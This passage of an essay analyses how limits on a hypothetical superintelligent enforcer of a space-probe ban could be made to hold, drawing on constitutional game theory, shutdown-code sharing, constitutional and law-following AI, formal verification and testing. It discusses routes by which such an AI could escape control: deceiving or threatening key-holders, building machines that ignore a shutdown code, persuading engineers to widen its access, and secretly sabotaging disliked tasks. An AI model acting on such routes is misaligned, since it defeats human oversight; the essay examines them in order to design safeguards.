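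The review body would certify amendments by checking facts that outsiders could also check, such as the number of votes, the dates and the signatures of officials in several countries. If people disputed the result, the enforcer could still hold suspicious ships for short periods, but it would lose the power to do anything irreversible until the review body ruled. The enforcer would therefore gain little by prolonging the dispute. As long as the holds remained in force, would-be colonizers could not get a probe out by falsely claiming to have won the vote.

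People could also rehearse the enforcer's retirement. For one month each year, it might hand over a region to human inspectors and switch off its machines there. This would test whether the inspectors could manage without it and whether the off switches worked. It would be weaker evidence of whether the enforcer would accept permanent retirement, because an enforcer due to return in a month has little reason to resist.

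## What could make the limits hold against the strongest party

No clause can stop an enforcer that has decided to ignore it. Nor can a clause stop a president who commands an army, yet many such presidents leave office when they lose an election. Political scientists call a constitution *self-enforcing* if everyone strong enough to break it expects to lose more than they would gain from breaking it.

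Few constitutions hold against the strongest party for long. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 have a half-life of sixteen years. If failures continued at that rate, about one constitution in 5,800 would last the 200 years that Goertzel planned for his AI Nanny.

### A ruler who needs support

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models obedience as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, say, farmers and merchants. The ruler can stay in power with the support of either group but falls if both resist.

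In an illustrative version of the game, if the ruler respects everyone's rights, the ruler gets 2 and each group gets 8. Robbing a group takes 6 from it but gives the ruler only 3, because confiscation also destroys wealth. A group that resists loses 1, whether or not it succeeds. If both groups resist, they keep their property and the ruler gets nothing. The table lists the payoffs in the order ruler, farmers, merchants.

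| Who resists | Ruler robs both groups | Ruler robs only the merchants |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0, 7, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Only the farmers | 8, 1, 2 | 5, 7, 2 |
| Only the merchants | 8, 2, 1 | 5, 8, 1 |
| Neither | 8, 2, 2 | 5, 8, 2 |

When the ruler robs both groups, each group gets a payoff of 2 if it stays quiet, 7 if both resist, and 1 if it resists alone. Each therefore does better by resisting only if it expects the other to resist too. A country can put up with a tyrant it could overthrow because nobody expects anyone else to act.

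Robbing only the merchants is safer for the ruler. The farmers get 8 if they stand aside and 7 if they help, so the merchants resist alone and lose. The farmers have a reason to help only if they might be robbed next, since giving up 1 today is worthwhile if it prevents a loss of 6 later. Both groups must also agree on which acts they will resist. A constitution can settle this in advance, so that everyone recognizes a violation and expects others to recognize it too.

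If the enforcer wrongly closed only the mining cooperative's shipyard, that would be like robbing the merchants. The United States and China would lose nothing by standing aside, unless they thought their own shipyards might be next.

Communication makes united resistance easier. The economists Cason and Mui had people play a similar game in a laboratory. When the potential victims could not communicate, leaders left everyone alone in only 7% of cases. When they could tell each other whether they intended to resist, this rose to 25–37%, even though nobody had to keep their word. Leaders still abused their power most of the time. An enforcer that ran the communication networks could make resistance harder, so people should keep some networks that it does not control.

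Rulers also need officials. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that well-known human rights laws can affect whether administrators expect one another to obey when a government asks them to violate those rights. A police officer who expects colleagues to refuse an illegal order has less to fear from refusing it too. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) explains why a leader might welcome limits. Supporters will not fight for a leader who may cheat them after victory, so the leader has a reason to let them meet and to accept that together they could remove him.

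### England after 1688

The best-known historical case is England. The Stuart kings often broke or changed the terms of their loans, so lenders were wary and credit was expensive. After James II lost the throne to William and Mary in the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to make major changes to taxes or loans, and Parliament agreed to fund the government. The threat to remove a king who broke the bargain was credible because England had already removed two in forty years. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that these institutions made the government's commitment to respect property rights credible. Within nine years, the government's debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, which was possible only because people were willing to lend.

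Sussman and Yafeh dispute part of this account in a paper with the same main title. They find that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of British government debt stayed high, and even rose, in the decades after 1688. Interest rates also fluctuated with wars and political instability during much of the eighteenth century. Their evidence suggests that lenders took a long time to trust the new arrangement, and that something else may have eventually won them over. Governments might be just as slow to trust a new enforcer.

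Giving several bodies a veto does not guarantee credibility either. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, considers an economy divided between owners of capital, who have lent the government money, and landowners, who pay taxes to service the debt. If landowners control every body with a veto, none of those bodies has much reason to prevent a default. Likewise, an enforcer's mandate could require the consent of five governments and still fail to protect the miners if all five wanted the miners' asteroid.

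The Crown accepted limits partly because they were useful to it. A king whom Parliament could restrain was able to borrow more and fight longer wars. An enforcer that needed governments to share their sensor data might also gain from limits that led those governments to trust it. If it could build all the sensors it needed, their trust would be much less useful to it.

### A ruler who needs nobody

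In the game, the ruler always falls if both groups resist. An enforcer with a decisive strategic advantage might survive. Let *q* be the chance that united resistance succeeds. A ruler who robs both groups and meets united resistance gets 8 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Respecting everyone's rights, which is worth 2, is better for the ruler only if

8 × (1 − *q*) < 2

so *q* has to be above 75%. Each group gets 7 if united resistance succeeds and 1 if it fails, or 1 + 6*q* on average, compared with 2 for staying quiet. Resistance is therefore worth attempting when *q* is above about 17%.

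When *q* is between 17% and 75%, people are willing to fight, but the ruler robs them anyway. Below 17%, resisting no longer makes sense, and an outsider might mistake the lack of resistance for consent. A decisive strategic advantage brings *q* close to zero, which removes the deterrent even if everyone recognizes the violation and wants to resist. An AI that operates its own machines also has no officials who might refuse its orders and no supporters it must reward.

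The enforcer may have no interest in anyone's wealth, but the same reasoning applies to whatever it does want. If it wants to stop probes, closing every shipyard would help. Let *b* be the value to the enforcer of staying within its mandate, and let *g* be the value of successfully going beyond it. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, the enforcer stays within its mandate when

(1 − *q*) × *g* < *b*

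People can keep *q* high by retaining some power outside the enforcer. Alternatively, designers can try to make *g* smaller than *b*, so that the enforcer would not overstep even if nobody could stop it.

### Keeping power outside the enforcer

From 1689, England's Parliament authorized military discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who stopped summoning Parliament would soon have had no lawful means of running his army. An enforcer could similarly depend on people if its machines needed parts that only human-run factories made. If 5% of the machines broke down each month and nobody replaced them, about 54% would still work after a year (0.95^12). The pressure on the enforcer would build slowly, and it could use the year to learn to make the parts itself. Letting it earn its own money, as *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests, would weaken this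 dependence further.

People could also keep a weapon that disables the enforcer. Nine governments might each hold part of a shutdown code that works with any six parts. Six governments following the agreed procedure could then disarm the enforcer, but a would-be colonizer with three allies could not. Dividing the code this way makes the strength of those entitled to correct the enforcer (*c*) greater than the strength of those who would break the ban (*v*), even if some governments belong to both groups.

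But to survive, an enforcer would need to win over, deceive or threaten only four of the nine. It might also build machines that ignored the code, so somebody would have to test the switch regularly. And the switch makes enforcement less reliable. If violators had a 1% chance each year of obtaining six parts, they would have a nearly 40% chance of succeeding within fifty years.

A rival AI is the only check that could grow as fast as the enforcer. But it could also help someone launch a probe, and the two systems might collude or go to war. A design that bans comparable AIs, like the one in the night-watchman essay, gives up this protection.

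One reader of the essay questioned whether states need a superintelligence to make commitments, since they could already agree to attack anyone who breaks a rule with nuclear weapons. The reader thought states seldom make such commitments because they don't know what they want to commit to, and that better technology would not solve this. A treaty backed by threats would leave all the power in human hands. It would work for a ban on building large shipyards, which states can bomb, but retaliating after a launch would not bring the probe back.

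Outside power may also fade even if the enforcer does nothing wrong. Another reader listed *gradual disempowerment* among the catastrophes that could still happen under a night watchman. In this scenario, people lose influence as machines take over the work that made them necessary. The reader added that enforced peace might help, since states would be under less pressure to compete economically. But if people came to rely on AI to run the parts factories and guard the shutdown codes, *q* could fall over decades while the enforcer obeyed every rule.

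In Forethought's plan for other star systems, outside help might come far too late, so the limits on each colony's AI would have to hold without that help.

### Training an AI on a written text

The most developed way to build limits into the AI itself is to train it on written principles. In Anthropic's original version, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles. Further training then rewards answers that fit the principles. If this worked perfectly, an enforcer trained on its mandate would place little or no value on exceeding it.

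The company that does the training can also undo it. The political economist Andrew Hall makes this criticism of Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). Hall considers the document thoughtful but calls it "enlightened absolutism, written down", because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and could rewrite it at any time. He compares the company to Frederick the Great, the Prussian king who believed in religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no structure that bound his successors. Anthropic's values may not survive a stock-market listing, a takeover or a new chief executive.

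Hall distinguishes three kinds of AI dictatorship, in which a company, a government or the AI itself holds power. Anthropic's constitution addresses all three and includes an instruction to resist even Anthropic's own attempts to concentrate power. But Anthropic could drop that instruction when it trains a later model, or train the model to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical.

As a first step, Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only job would be to prevent these dictatorships. The board would have a contractual right to see safety evaluations and internal deliberations. A board vote or an employee petition could delay any deployment for 90 days while independent experts reviewed it. If competitors might gain from the delay, a company could promise to accept outside review once the others did.

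Such a board could delay any retraining of the enforcer by 90 days. This would make it harder for the builders to change the mandate in secret, but it would also delay urgent repairs. The board can stop only people, so a contractual delay will not restrain the AI if training has failed to make it follow its governing text.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, would take the writing of the constitution away from the company. In his hourglass-shaped process, the public would first learn about the technology and submit proposals. A small group of experts, policymakers and representatives would draft the text, largely in private so that they could bargain frankly. The public would then debate the draft and ratify it, perhaps by referendum. Every powerful model in the country, public or private, would have to be trained on the result. Liability protection or fines would give companies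 a reason to comply, and independent auditors could test their models.

A special AI court would apply the text to particular cases and publish its rulings, which developers would use to train later models, including the next version of the enforcer. The miners might ask the court whether a robot that prints its own spare parts is "self-replicating". If the court said no, anyone could point out a later decision that contradicted that ruling.

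This process answers much of Hall's criticism, because no company could rewrite the text alone. But it has drawbacks, several of which Abiri acknowledges. Developers cannot constantly retrain models already in use, so an old enforcer might go on seizing robots that the court had declared legal. The enforcer could cite a precedent for each decision, but nobody could be sure that the precedent was its real reason. Different countries might adopt incompatible texts, but the probe ban needs one text for everyone. Abiri also explicitly assumes that training on a constitution works as its developers say.

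### AIs that obey the law

Another approach is to train AIs to obey existing laws. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues warn about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to break the law for their owners. Agents should refuse illegal orders, particularly when they work for governments. They would then play part of the role of a police officer who refuses to carry out an abuse.

An enforcer that follows the law would have an advantage over one that follows a fixed text, because legislatures and courts can change what the law requires without retraining the enforcer. But it might look for a favourable interpretation where the law is unclear. If its operators could remove its loyalty to the law and leave its other abilities intact, it would protect people only from operators who chose not to remove that loyalty.

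*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the idea to relations between states. It describes agents that generally follow their owners' instructions but refuse to violate a designated treaty. A government could deploy such agents to show other governments that it intends to keep its promises.

Thousands of ordinary AIs could help uphold the probe ban without any one of them being powerful enough to dominate the world. If every advanced AI that designed rockets or ran a shipyard refused to work on an unlicensed probe, a would-be colonizer would have to build one without their help. But a government might keep one secret AI that ignored the treaty, and that might be enough to build a probe. Other governments would therefore need a way to verify how each state had trained its AIs, including undeclared ones.

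### What a proof can and cannot show

Training makes good behaviour more likely, but an enforcer may need something closer to certainty. In *formal verification*, engineers specify exactly what a program may do, then prove mathematically that it never does anything else. A separate proof checker, usually a much simpler program, confirms each step of the proof.

In 2009 Australian researchers finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The code was about 8,700 lines long, and the proof was about 200,000 lines. The proof covered every possible input, which no amount of testing could do, but it explicitly assumed, among other things, that the hardware worked correctly. In 2014 other researchers showed that repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip could change data in neighbouring rows, an effect that a proof about software alone would not predict.

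For the probe ban, engineers could prove that the program controlling an engine lock never activates it without two valid signatures and always releases it after 24 hours unless the review body extends the hold. The proof would not show that the sensor data about the ship was accurate or that "self-replicating" was well defined. If the specification allowed the enforcer to cut power to an inhabited station, a program that did so could still be proved to meet the specification.

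A trained neural network is much harder to verify, because nobody wrote its rules. It consists of numbers adjusted during training, and the reasons for its behaviour may be spread across billions of them. Researchers have proved some properties of small networks. In 2017, for example, a team led by Guy Katz studied networks of 300 artificial neurons designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved that, over a given range of distances and speeds, a network would not report "clear of conflict" while another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

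The team could state that property in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has a comparable formula for "this AI is not planning to escape its overseers". Such a formula would have to cover every plan the AI might make and every way it might influence people. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, so the labour that went into seL4 is much less of an obstacle, but a better prover does not help if nobody can state the property.

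One reader of the night-watchman essay thought this problem might be permanent, arguing that every attempt to build AI from clear-cut rules has failed and that systems that do show intelligence have only some probability of doing what people want. The claim about rules is too sweeping, since chess programs built on explicit rules beat world champions. But the strongest general systems are trained networks, and nobody has proved that any of them will keep to a mandate.

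A more practical design surrounds an unverified network with a small verified program. The network could propose any action, but the program would let the machinery carry out only a few listed ones, such as locking an engine for a day. The program might also cap the number of locks so the network could not ground every ship at once. This could keep the enforcer's authority narrow as long as the network has no other way to act. A very capable AI might find another way, for example by persuading an engineer to connect it to other machines, and the proof of the program would not cover what the engineer did.

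### What tests of current models can show

Without a proof, people would have to judge an enforcer largely by tests. Tests of current models can reveal faults in a training method while developers can still correct them. But a current model may be safe only because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. An enforcer would be designed to be strong enough to defeat governments, so weakness could not make it safe.

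Tests may also miss a hidden refusal. A conscience could be valuable if it made the enforcer openly refuse an unlawful order. But the enforcer could also hide its refusal by doing the work badly. If voters ordered it to help build a weaker successor, for example, and the successor kept failing its tests, reviewers would not know whether the job was hard or the enforcer was failing on purpose.

Comparing many similar tasks could expose this kind of sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the enforcer succeeds at 90% of ordinary tasks but only 80% of equally hard ones that it secretly objects to. Reliably detecting that difference by ordinary statistical standards takes about 200 independent tasks of each kind. A review body could collect that many routine inspection reports, but not that many examples of a decision that comes once in a century, such as whether to accept retirement.

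Good behaviour by current models is weaker evidence than it may seem that a dominant AI would respect its limits. Developers can still retrain current models or switch them off, so a model that obeys only because it expects to lose a fight may behave the same way as one that is loyal to its principles. Experimenters can try to convince a model that it has escaped all control, but a capable model may suspect a test. Nobody has observed an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, and the first observation might come too late to be useful.

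Testing also cannot establish the reliability that some designs need. If an enforcer passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the usual conclusion, with 95% confidence, is that it fails in fewer than about 3/*n* of such cases. Showing by tests alone that the chance of failure is below one in 10^15, as Forethought's goal might require, would take about 3 × 10^15 tests, or about 95 million years at one test per second.

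### Whether a guarantee would be enough

Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code. It is optimistic that such guarantees are possible, and expects that people can eventually build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks. Backups, error correction and verified software might then provide a level of reliability that is not possible today.

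Forethought argues for accepting the remaining risk because the alternatives may be worse. Without any enforcer, one colony might destroy all the others. An AI that made every important decision would take away people's freedom, and a universe filled with identical blissful minds would lack diversity. Forethought therefore thinks its watchman may involve close to the least lock-in that can prevent a catastrophe. One reader of the night-watchman essay went further and tentatively favoured such a system as the permanent basis of government.

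The optimism may be justified, since verified software already exists and AI is making proofs much easier to produce. But Forethought wants a guarantee about what a superintelligence will do in the world, and existing proofs cover much simpler things. Until someone can prove such a guarantee, Forethought's own condition counts against building the watchman.

Some critics would reject the plan even if the gap closed. One reader argued that anyone who could build a reliable night watchman might do better to build a superintelligence that maximized human flourishing. Another argued that if extinction is a real possibility, nobody should give an AI the power to settle international conflicts, and that if it is not, people should give the AI much more ambitious values. But governments that could agree to ban unlicensed probes might never agree on what flourishing is. If they chose a bad definition,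 an AI that pursued it everywhere would also do far more harm than one that was too strict about spacecraft.

Another reader worried that a global monopoly on violence is "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism", which they considered an existential risk in itself. They preferred freedom and faster work on defensive technology, because the enforcer might be corrupted, misaligned or permanent. Strong guarantees could deal with corruption and misalignment, but they might make the danger of permanence worse, since an enforcer that never malfunctions gives people fewer reasons and opportunities to remove it.

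The most basic objection came from a reader who thought it illegitimate to hand all power to one machine, even for noble ends, and who found it hard to believe in an AI that was "in charge of the world, but also really chill". This resembles the objection that a kind master is still a master. Proving that the AI would always keep to its mandate would not answer this objection, because people would still live under a power they could not remove. They could answer it by keeping enough power outside the AI to retire it, but they would have to accept the risk that some of that power might one day help a probe escape.
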